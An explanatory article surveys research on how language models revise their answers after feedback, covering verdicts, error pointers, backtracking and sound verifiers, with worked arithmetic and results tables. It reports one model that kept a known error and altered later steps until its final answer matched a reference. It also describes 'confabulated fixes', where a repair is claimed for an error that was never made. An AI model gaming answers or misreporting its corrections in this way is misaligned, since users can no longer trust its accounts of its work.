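# Localized error pointers and holistic critique in model self-revision

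## What feedback can tell a model about its mistake

In self-revision, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, rewrites its own answer after receiving a comment on it. The comment may be only that the answer is wrong, or it may be a detailed account of the faults. The model writes the new version with the original request, its draft and the comment in its input, and the cycle can repeat. The model that rewrites a draft is called the reviser.

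Such requests are common. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some form of revision. Some users named the parts they wanted changed, while others simply wanted something better. Coding agents follow the same loop, in which the agent proposes an edit, the user criticises it, and the agent revises. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant pattern in agent use today. Sometimes the reviewer is another program. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running Claude models in such loops, recommends giving the model a way to verify its own work and having a second agent with fresh context review the code.

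Early studies disagreed on whether models can correct themselves at all, and *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still found no consensus. The studies are hard to compare partly because researchers have used "feedback" to mean very different things. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) criticized designers of written feedback for relying on intuition about what is useful, and used research on teaching to describe feedback more systematically.

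### One wrong answer and the feedback it could receive

Take a small problem. Each of 24 pupils buys 3 pens at $2 each, and the shop takes 25% off the bill. What do they pay altogether? A model writes this draft:

1. 24 pupils × 3 pens = 72 pens
2. 72 pens × $2 = $154
3. 25% of $154 = $38.50
4. $154 − $38.50 = $115.50

The mistake is in step 2, where the product should be $144. Steps 3 and 4 contain no new mistakes, but they use the wrong product from step 2. The correct bill is $144 minus $36, or $108.

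The least informative feedback is a verdict ("The answer is wrong"). An error pointer adds only a location ("The first error is in step 2"). A diagnosis states what is wrong ("the multiplication is off"), and a remedy supplies the correct content ("72 × $2 is $144"). They differ in how much work they leave the reviser. After a verdict alone, the reviser has to search four steps, recognise the error, recompute the product and carry the new figure through to the end. A pointer removes the search, while a remedy leaves only the new figure to carry through.

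These kinds of feedback do not always include one another, since a remedy or a diagnosis can leave out where the mistake is. "The total should be $108" gives the reviser the correct answer, but the reviser still has to find the error. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models on written criticism, compares a bare statement that the solution is incorrect with the same statement plus the true answer, which is feedback of this sort, and with a step-by-step critique written by a model. A teacher who writes "arithmetic slip" at the foot of the page gives a diagnosis without a location.

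How finely feedback locates the error is thus a separate matter from what it conveys about the error. Borges and colleagues treat this granularity as one of ten features that a feedback-giver can adjust, running from remarks on the whole answer down through paragraph, sentence and word to the token, the short chunk of text that a model reads and writes as a unit. For the pens problem the combinations look like this:

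| Place named | Pointer only | With a diagnosis | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole answer) | No pointer possible; the verdict "The answer is wrong." | "The method is right, but there is an arithmetic slip." | "The total should be $108." |
| Step | "The first error is in step 2." | "The product in step 2 is wrong." | "Step 2 should come to $144." |
| Phrase | "The error is in '= $154'." | "'= $154' is not the product of 72 and 2." | "'= $154' should read '= $144'." |
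| Token (here, one digit) | "The error is in the middle digit of 154." | "The middle digit of 154 is one too high." | "Change the 5 in 154 to a 4." |

Each step of this draft fills one line, so a pointer to a line is also a pointer to a step. In a computer program, the line is the more natural unit. The table also shows where the distinction between locating an error and diagnosing it becomes less clear. A pointer to the middle digit of 154 contains no diagnosis, but it implies most of one.

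A critic can also be wrong about the place, the diagnosis or the remedy independently. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) lists types of faulty criticism, including citing a correct sentence as wrong, describing a real flaw inaccurately, and suggesting a change that introduces new problems. A critic of the pens draft could object to the 72 pens, which are correct. It could also pick out step 2 but blame a misread price, or find the faulty multiplication but propose another wrong figure, $142. Experimenters who want to study the reviser alone avoid these mistakes by using an oracle location, a true error location that comes from human labels or an exact checker. Some create the errors themselves. For *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 turn correct solutions into faulty ones and specified that the data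 should record the number of the wrong step and the type of error.

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes three roles, a writer, a critic and a reviser, and one model may fill all of them. The critic may also be another model, a program or a person, and each of these sources can give more than one kind of feedback. A program that compares $115.50 with an answer key can give only a verdict, but one that recalculates every line can also name step 2 and supply the $144. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction among verifiers, which signal when correction is needed but only sometimes where. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) classifies the feedback that users give in ordinary chats, separating messages that only tell the model it was wrong from those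 that add information about the error or how to fix it.

How far the reviser can rely on feedback depends on its source. The reviser can trust every verdict from a sound verifier, which is a program that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. A model rereading its own draft can produce any sentence in the table above, whether or not it is true.

### Holistic criticism and pointers to a requirement

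A holistic critique addresses the draft as a whole, without pointing to a particular place in it. The least informative kind is a bare verdict. A much more detailed one might say that the pens draft is clearly laid out and applies the discount at the right stage, but that its arithmetic is careless. Both are holistic, but only the longer comment includes a diagnosis. A finding that pointers beat "holistic feedback" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters used.

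A pointer doesn't have to name a passage. If an essay omits the main counterargument, the critic has no faulty sentence to underline and can only name the unmet requirement. Lee and colleagues test this kind of feedback with 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. In the guided setting, the model receives the items that its last version failed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% in this setting by its fifth version, a rise of 79.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over the same number of turns when asked only to improve its answer. Not all of this gap is due to location. The researchers derived many of the checklists from reference answers, so an unmet item can be partly a remedy because it reveals what the correct answer should contain.

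Yen and colleagues gave five models 30 tasks each that call for reasoning with specialist knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. Pooling the results, they measured the share of requirements failed on the first attempt that the best later attempt met. Fresh attempts with no feedback met 36.5% of them, and attempts made with a verdict after each failure met 34.4%. A written critique from a model that had not seen the grading criteria did about as well as no feedback, at 36.8%. When the critic had the criteria, the figure rose to 73.8%, but the comparison does not separate the value of learning which requirement failed from the value of being told how to satisfy it.

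A verdict alone can still help some models. On two sets of programming tasks, the same researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 percentage points higher when it was told only that its code had failed than when it made five independent attempts. They attributed this to the model's ability to work out for itself why the code failed. For two other models on the same tasks, the verdict made almost no difference.

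### When revision pays

Measuring the effect of feedback on revision requires two rates. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong drafts that become right after revision. The damage rate, *d*, is the share of right drafts that become wrong.

Let *A* be the share of drafts that were right to begin with. After revision, a fraction 1 − *d* of those are still right. The wrong drafts make up a share 1 − *A* of the total, and a fraction *c* of them have become right. Adding the two groups gives

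accuracy after revision = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

Subtracting the original accuracy *A* leaves a net change of (1 − *A*)*c* − *Ad*. The change is positive when the corrections, (1 − *A*)*c*, outnumber the damaged answers, *Ad*. Provided *d* is above zero, that is the same as

*c*/*d* > *A*/(1 − *A*)

The ratio of correction rate to damage rate that a model needs for revision to improve its accuracy grows quickly as the model gets better. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model that is right 75% of the time needs a correction rate more than 3 times its damage rate, and a model that is right 95% of the time needs one more than 19 times as high.

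Suppose, for illustration, that a reviser repairs 30% of wrong drafts (*c*) and damages 5% of right ones (*d*). Out of 1,000 drafts of which 600 are right, it repairs 120 and damages 30, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. If 900 of the 1,000 are right, the same reviser repairs 30 and damages 45, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. With these rates, the gain disappears once initial accuracy reaches *c*/(*c* + *d*), or about 86%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to many rounds by treating the two rates as constant. On that assumption, accuracy moves towards *c*/(*c* + *d*) whether it starts above or below it, so with repeated revision both sets of drafts in this example would approach 86% accuracy.

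In real models, too, the effect of revision on accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems like the one about the pens. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it also spoiled 3.2% of a far larger number of right answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 openly available models revise their answers with no outside feedback. Two of them repaired the same share of their wrong answers, 35.0%, though on different tasks. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on GSM8K, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The smaller model gained 25.5 points, despite damaging 19.1% of its right answers, because it had so few right answers to lose. The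 larger one damaged only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points.

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng proposed the inequality as a rule for deciding whether to keep revising and tested it on seven models and three sets of questions. Self-correction lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and several other models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points, o3-mini gained 3.4, and o4-mini did not change. The models that avoided a loss all had damage rates below 0.5%. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify first cut its damage rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain.

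That 0.5% threshold is best taken as a description of those models on those questions. The inequality sets no fixed limit on damage, and revision can improve accuracy even at damage rates well above 0.5%. *REIN* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on its drafts and withhold an answer where necessary, reports 82 corrections among 747 wrong drafts and 22 losses among 2,454 right ones. The damage rate is 0.9%, but the correction rate is about 12 times as high. Since roughly 77% of the drafts were right, a correction rate a little over 3 times the damage rate would have been enough to improve accuracy.

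A model's correction rate and damage rate both depend on its input, so they are useful for comparing kinds of feedback. Yang and colleagues changed only the wording of the request to Llama-3-8B. A prompt that urged it to look for errors raised the average correction rate from 29.3% to 48.7% and the damage rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both. Extra material in the input can also increase damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the input also included material that another model had written to help, it broke 100.

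Accurate verdicts mainly reduce the damage rate. If a sound verifier passes only wrong drafts to the reviser, no right draft is at risk and *d* is zero. Reitich illustrates this with 2024 figures from Huang and colleagues for GPT-4 on 200 word problems. When the model revised unaided, its score fell from 191 to 183. When the experimenters let it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, its score rose to 195, and all four additional correct answers must be corrections. An error pointer has to improve on this by raising the correction rate, so the first thing to establish about localized feedback is whether it gets more of those wrong drafts repaired than the verdict alone would.

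The two rates, however, measure only whether the result is right. A reviser told that step 2 is wrong might discard the whole draft and start again, calculating that a discounted pen costs $1.50 and 72 of them cost $108. The answer is correct and counts as a correction, but the reviser has thrown away a sound first step and a sound method when changing three figures would have been enough. This is over-editing, which means changing more of a draft than the correction requires. It does no harm in a pens problem, but in a long program or a contract, a person has to check every needless change again. It therefore matters whether a pointer keeps the reviser's changes close to the error or leads to a general rewrite.

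It also matters whether a revision fixes the real error. A reviser that knows only that $115.50 is wrong might say it had miscounted the pens and change 72 to 75, or keep the $154 and alter the discount. Either would be a confabulated fix, a change presented as a repair that addresses a nonexistent error or leaves the real one in place. The score would show only that the draft was still wrong, although the new version also describes a mistake the model never made. A pointer might prevent confabulated fixes by directing the reviser to the real error, but a mistaken pointer might equally prompt them.

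## Finding an error and correcting it are different abilities

To revise a faulty draft without help, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. A revision can fail at any of these steps, and a score based only on the final answer doesn't show which. The best-known early experiments on self-correction used such scores, and their results were discouraging.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in their input. GPT-4 dropped from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 GSM8K word problems after one round, and to 178 after a second. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on these problems, but on CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about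 everyday knowledge, a single round cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that set are often plausible, and the researchers suspected that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. Rewording the request changed the size of the loss. After one round on the word problems, Llama 2 scored 58.0% when asked to verify its answer and explain, compared with 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems. None of the three wordings tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised either model above its starting accuracy.

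When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to choose which answers to revise, GPT-3.5 improved, as GPT-4 did, rising from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Part of that gain comes from getting another try, which helps a lot on a multiple-choice question with only a few options left. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Their figures are consistent with that, but they measure the whole cycle of reviewing and rewriting, so they can't show whether the models failed to notice errors, locate them or fix them.

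The same study found that some apparent gains from revision had other causes. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated word problems for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, they reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Another task asked the model to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, and earlier researchers had reported that revision raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%. Their first request had not made clear that every word was required. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first request, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%. A claim that a type of feedback helps therefore needs a comparison with fresh attempts that use the same instructions and about the same amount of computation.

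Newer models do better, especially on tasks where they can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that included satisfiability puzzles, which ask for a set of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after revision. By their counts, it repaired about 74% of its wrong answers and damaged none of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the same model repaired about 20% of its wrong answers but damaged 38% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The procedures differed a little because the BBEH questions included a separate written critique, but within BBEH, too, revision helped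 more on the kinds of problem that two other models had rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

In that study, revision improved the five models' pooled score on every benchmark, so the general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning no longer holds, though it still describes many of them. Zhang tested smaller and mostly older open models and found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the BoolQ reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a set of questions about cause and effect.

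### Backtracking from a known error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change hands, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. For the first four kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles. The researchers deliberately included many failures, and 255 of the 300 solutions for each hand-marked kind of puzzle had wrong answers.

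The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.87% when it judged each step in turn. PaLM 2 had written all the solutions, so GPT-4's score measures how well it finds another model's errors. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, never scored above 24.65%.

Closer checking found more mistakes but also produced more false alarms. On the bracket puzzles, GPT-4 located 7% of the mistakes when it read the whole solution and gave a single answer, and 44% when it reasoned at length about every step. The same change reduced the share of mistake-free solutions that it identified as such from 98% to 14%. Each extra judgment is another chance for a false alarm, so a long solution with no mistakes is unlikely to pass a dozen separate checks.

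To test correction on its own, Tyen and colleagues took the true location from the labels and used it for backtracking, in which a program cuts the draft just before its first error and has the model continue from there. The procedure had five steps:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always chooses the most probable next token.
2. The program looks up the first wrong step. If the solution has none, the program leaves it alone.
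3. The program deletes the wrong step and everything after it, then asks PaLM 2 for the next step at temperature 1, which allows less probable choices.
4. Because the new step is often identical to the deleted one, the program draws eight candidates and looks for one that differs.
5. With the new step in place, PaLM 2 writes the rest of the solution at temperature 0.

Regenerating part of a solution gives the model another chance even if the cut is in the wrong place, so the researchers also ran the same procedure from randomly chosen steps for comparison. The table gives their results and the break-even accuracy *c*/(*c* + *d*) calculated from each pair of rates. The procedure lowers the accuracy of a model that starts above this level.

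| Puzzle (average steps) | Wrong drafts corrected: true / random location | Right drafts damaged: true / random location | Break-even accuracy: true / random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting (11.7) | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% | 68% / 43% |
| Shuffled objects (5.4) | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% | 87% / 75% |
| Logical deduction (8.3) | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% | 76% / 62% |
| Arithmetic (5.0) | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% | no limit / 54% |
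| Brackets (24.5) | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% | 73% / 24% |

Backtracking to the true location of the error gave a correction rate 1.7 to 3.5 times as high as backtracking to a random location, depending on the puzzle. The ratio was largest for the bracket puzzle, where the solutions were longest and a random cut was least likely to land near the error. On the shuffled objects puzzle, backtracking corrected 43.92% of wrong drafts with the true location and 20.39% with a random one, so nearly half of its apparent benefit there came from trying again.

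Even with a perfect error locator, this procedure can lower a good model's accuracy. On the shuffled objects task, backtracking from the true error location raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the initial answers were right. For a random location, the threshold is about 75%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the same task, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. These thresholds are approximate because the set had only 45 right answers, and the 6.67% damage rate means that backtracking made three of them wrong. One more damaged answer would lower the 87% threshold to 83%, and one fewer would raise it to 91%.

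A true error location can damage a right answer when the draft reached that answer despite a mistake. All the damaged answers came from such drafts, because the program cuts a draft only where it contains a wrong step. These drafts were common. In the logical deduction set, 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake and 45 had the right answer, so at least 39 right answers came from solutions with a mistake. A sound verifier that checked the final answer first would have kept all of these drafts out of the procedure and removed the break-even limit.

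Human labels are usually unavailable outside an experiment, so Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying quality. A locator with 60% accuracy, for example, gave the true error location for 60% of the drafts and a wrong one for the rest. On most of the puzzles, they judged backtracking effective once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. That range is only a rough guide, because it marks where the correction rate exceeds the damage rate. This is the break-even condition for a model that starts with half its drafts correct, so a stronger model would need a better locator. On three of the five puzzles, even random cuts had a higher correction rate than damage rate.

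The error locators they could build fell well short. They trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It located errors better than the larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%.

### What a restart gains over a fresh attempt

A simple calculation shows why it can help to keep the beginning of a failed draft. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the first error was in step 8, a program can keep the first seven steps and have the model redo only the last three, which succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. For a solution of *n* steps with the first error in step *k*, the general formula is

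chance of success after restarting = *p*^(*n* − *k* + 1)

where *p* is the probability of getting one step right. The whole gain comes from sound steps that the model doesn't have to repeat, so it depends on how late the error occurs. With the first error in step 2, a restart succeeds 39% of the time, hardly better than starting again.

The calculation also shows that restarting too early does much less harm than restarting too late. A restart one step before the ideal place still succeeds 66% of the time, but a restart one step after it leaves the error in the draft, so the new version can't succeed if every step has to be right.

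Real steps are not independent, partly because errors lead to more errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied long runs by AI agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Cutting out the first error therefore saves work and removes a cause of later errors.

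However, a model that has written a wrong step after a particular beginning is likely to write it again after the same beginning, which is why Tyen and colleagues had to draw eight candidates. According to *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), fresh attempts also often repeat the dominant answer instead of offering new reasoning. In the ten-step example, the failure at step 8 suggests that the step is hard for this model. If the chance of getting it right is 0.3, restarting there succeeds only 24% of the time. A fresh attempt by the same route would succeed only 12% of the time, but one that took a different route might avoid the difficult step altogether, and backtracking rules out any route that branches off before the cut.

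Backtracking doesn't require the model to understand its mistake. A program used the error's location to cut the draft, and PaLM 2 received only the problem and the correct opening steps, with no sign that a longer draft had existed. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 could often continue correctly from those steps, which is the same ability it used to write the draft. For this reason, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising". An error pointer delivered as a message is a different intervention, because the faulty step stays in the input and the reviser has to work out what is wrong with it.

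### Letting the model choose where to restart

Samanta and colleagues had the model find its own errors instead of relying on the human labels. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its solution one step at a time and decides where each step ends. An answer key then shows only whether the answer is right, not where any error is. If the answer is wrong, the model rereads its numbered steps and names the first faulty one, and a program cuts the draft there and has the model continue. The cycle repeats until the answer is right or the model reaches the limit on rounds. The researchers tested eight open models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

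They report gains of 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step answers, but much of this has little to do with locating errors. On the AIME mathematics competition, the 120-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 70%, but writing the solution in separate steps had already brought it to 65% before any correction. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the smallest model rose from 22% with separate steps to 63% after correction. An answer key rejected each wrong choice, and under those conditions even a weak model will reach many right answers by elimination. On AIME, which has no options to choose from, the same model rose only from 5% to 12%. Unlike Tyen and colleagues, they did not compare the model's chosen restart points with random ones, so their totals can't show how much the model's choice of location contributed.

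Within the study, restarts that kept only text from before the first error produced a right answer two to four times as often as restarts that kept the error, a modest absolute difference of about 5 percentage points per attempt. About 63% of restarts excluded the error when the model worked in separate steps, compared with about 42% when it wrote continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. These figures depend on estimates of where the first error was, which came from three stronger models that agreed unanimously in only 51% of cases. When a problem needed several rounds, about 31% of attempts ended in the same answer as the previous attempt.

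A later study of training, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison with random restarts. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely, and had the model make new attempts starting partway through its failed drafts. On programming problems, restarting at random points worked about as well as standard training without restarts. Restarting just before the step the model itself had identified as wrong reached the same success rate two to three times faster and ended with a higher one.

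The model managed this even though Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of its chosen restart points came after the error. When the kept part did not contain the error, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when it did. The effect of removing the error may be smaller than that gap, since a model probably locates errors more easily in problems it is also more likely to solve. The 16.3% success rate also shows that the simple calculation is too strict, because a model can sometimes recover from an error left in the draft.

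Thought-ICS fared much worse when the model also had to judge whether the answer was wrong. A single check by the model flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers and left 66.9% of the right ones alone. Over the whole procedure, the models corrected 6.2% of wrong answers and damaged 10.9% of right ones. By the break-even formula, only a model that started below about 36% accuracy would gain. To reduce the damage, the researchers tried revising only when the model judged the answer wrong in all nine separate checks. The damage rate fell to 6.0%, but the correction rate fell to 3.5%, and the break-even accuracy barely changed, at about 37%.

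The 20-billion-parameter model shows how much bad verdicts can lower accuracy. Its first drafts on AIME, written in separate steps, were right 61% of the time, and unaided self-correction lowered that to 30%. Samanta and colleagues then added a rule that restored the first draft whenever the model called an answer wrong but could not find the error, or used up its rounds without accepting an answer. Accuracy rose to 63%, with most of the benefit coming from undoing revisions.

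The summary for general readers that accompanies *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* concludes that locating errors improves with model size while self-verification does not. The apparent conflict with Tyen and colleagues, who found that locating the mistake was the obstacle, comes from a difference in tasks. Tyen's models had to decide whether a solution contained a mistake as well as where it was, and only the exact step counted. In the Thought-ICS experiments with an answer key, the model was told that its answer was wrong, which makes the error easier to find, and naming a step somewhat before the error still counted as a clean restart.

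### Locating errors with the solution in view, and in long runs

A model might fail to find an error because it can't solve the problem itself. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by showing models a correct reference solution beside the faulty one. Given only the problem and the faulty solution, GPT-4o located the first error in 54.5% of 1,002 solutions to school-level problems and 39.3% of 2,077 solutions to harder problems. Adding the reference solution raised these figures to 63.6% and 43.7%. Choosing a step at random would give 18.3% and 9.5%.

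The improvement is small because two solutions to the same problem often have few steps in common. In the pens problem, a reference solution that took the discount off each pen first would have no line to compare with the faulty product in step 2. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the reference solution to follow the faulty solution's method, and then look for the error again. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder problems to 49.4%, and Llama3-70B's accuracy on the school-level problems from 49.5% to 61.3%.

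Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve math problems, got worse with each addition. On the school-level set, its score fell from 45.0% to 30.4% with the reference solution and to 19.1% with its own rewritten version. When rewriting, it often left the original error in place and changed later steps until the final answer matched the reference, even in a case where it could solve the faulty step correctly on its own. Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly associated with whether it could locate the error in someone else's solution.

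The type of error affected where the models located it. They tended to place errors that came from misunderstanding the question much later than they occurred. For backtracking, this is worse than placing them too early, because a late cut would keep the misunderstanding and discard only the calculations that followed from it.

Current models still identify the first error less reliably than errors in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. This is probably because an early mistake makes many later steps look wrong, and it is easier to recognise by step 12 that something has gone wrong than to trace it back to step 4.

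Errors are even harder to find in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in agent runs averaging around 30 steps, then asked six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell further as the runs grew longer. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on labelled runs, so size was not the obstacle.

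In these runs, agents could notice an error without correcting it, or correct one they had at first overlooked. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. They had no comparable tests to check whether a repair had worked.

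### When the pointer is the model's own guess

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models the location of a suspected error without deleting anything. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat each solved the same 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then asked each model to correct its own wrong solutions, once with a general request to check every step and once with a hint naming the step where the model itself had guessed it went wrong.

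With the hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% (from 45 to 26 of its 168 wrong solutions), and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8% (from 43 to 19 of 148). DeepSeek corrected more solutions with the hint, 8 instead of 5, but out of only 30. The paper's abstract states that location hints hurt all the models, which contradicts the DeepSeek result in its own table. DeepSeek's gain is too small to show that hints helped it, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 6% to 35% without the hint and from 12% to 46% with it.

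In the same data, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected 29.1% of them when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. Evidently, a model can reach the right answer by working through a problem again without ever identifying its mistake. However, the recognition figures are weak evidence of how well the models judge solutions, because Li collected them only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

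The drops for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are large enough to count as evidence about guessed locations. They have at least two possible explanations, both of which Li mentions. The guesses may often have been wrong, sending the model to a sound step and leaving the real error in place. Alternatively, naming any step may have tied the model to its original reasoning when it would have done better to start over. Li had no human labels to check the guesses against, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that a correct pointer would have hurt.

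## Verdicts, locations and explanations compared

Because Li's hints were guesses, they couldn't show the effect of a correct pointer. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using an exact checker to generate the feedback, or by planting the error themselves. They can then keep the task the same and change only how much information the reviser gets.

### Feedback from a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 on 100 examples of each of four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour each point in a network so that no two joined points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it has to plan moves that rearrange stacked blocks into a required pattern. Mystery Blocksworld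 is the same planning problem with unrelated words in place of the usual names. For example, one of the actions is called "succumb".

A sound verifier checked each answer. After a rejection, GPT-4 received a new prompt containing all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to 15 rounds. One version of the feedback gave only a verdict. Another described the first error, such as two connected vertices both colored red, or an action that could not be carried out and the condition it lacked. A third listed every error. For the Game of 24, the only feedback more detailed than a verdict was the value of the proposed expression, for example 12 instead of 24.

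For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Problem | Single answer | Verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
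| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the four problems, the extra information made no measurable difference. With 100 examples, a success rate of 38% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the three graph colouring results are indistinguishable. Stechly and colleagues point out that more feedback lowered performance in two domains, but in each, the model solved only four fewer examples with a full list of errors than with a verdict.

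Fresh attempts did about as well as feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and they cost less because the request does not grow with each round. Most of the improvement on these tasks came from more tries and a reliable check. Extra tries helped little without the check. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 scored 14% on graph colouring, slightly below its score with a single answer. Some newer models benefit more from a verdict. In the programming tests by Yen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better with verdicts than with independent attempts.

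The Game of 24 message may have added little because GPT-4 could usually work out an expression's value itself. In a separate test on expressions that equal 24, it calculated the right value for 81.6%. It labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression it had evaluated correctly.

When GPT-4 verified and criticised its own answers, accuracy fell from 16% to 2% on graph colouring, from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24, and from 4% to zero on Mystery Blocksworld. It rose only on Blocksworld, from 40% to 55%. GPT-4's verdicts explain most of these results. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its overall accuracy as a checker on these two problems was 72.4% and 79.6%, but most of the answers it checked were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4% and 79.4%. On Blocksworld and the Game of 24,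 by contrast, GPT-4 rejected only 15.5% and 20.7% of correct answers. Its explanations were also unreliable, and its criticisms of colourings often cited connections that didn't exist in the network.

### Why Blocksworld is the exception

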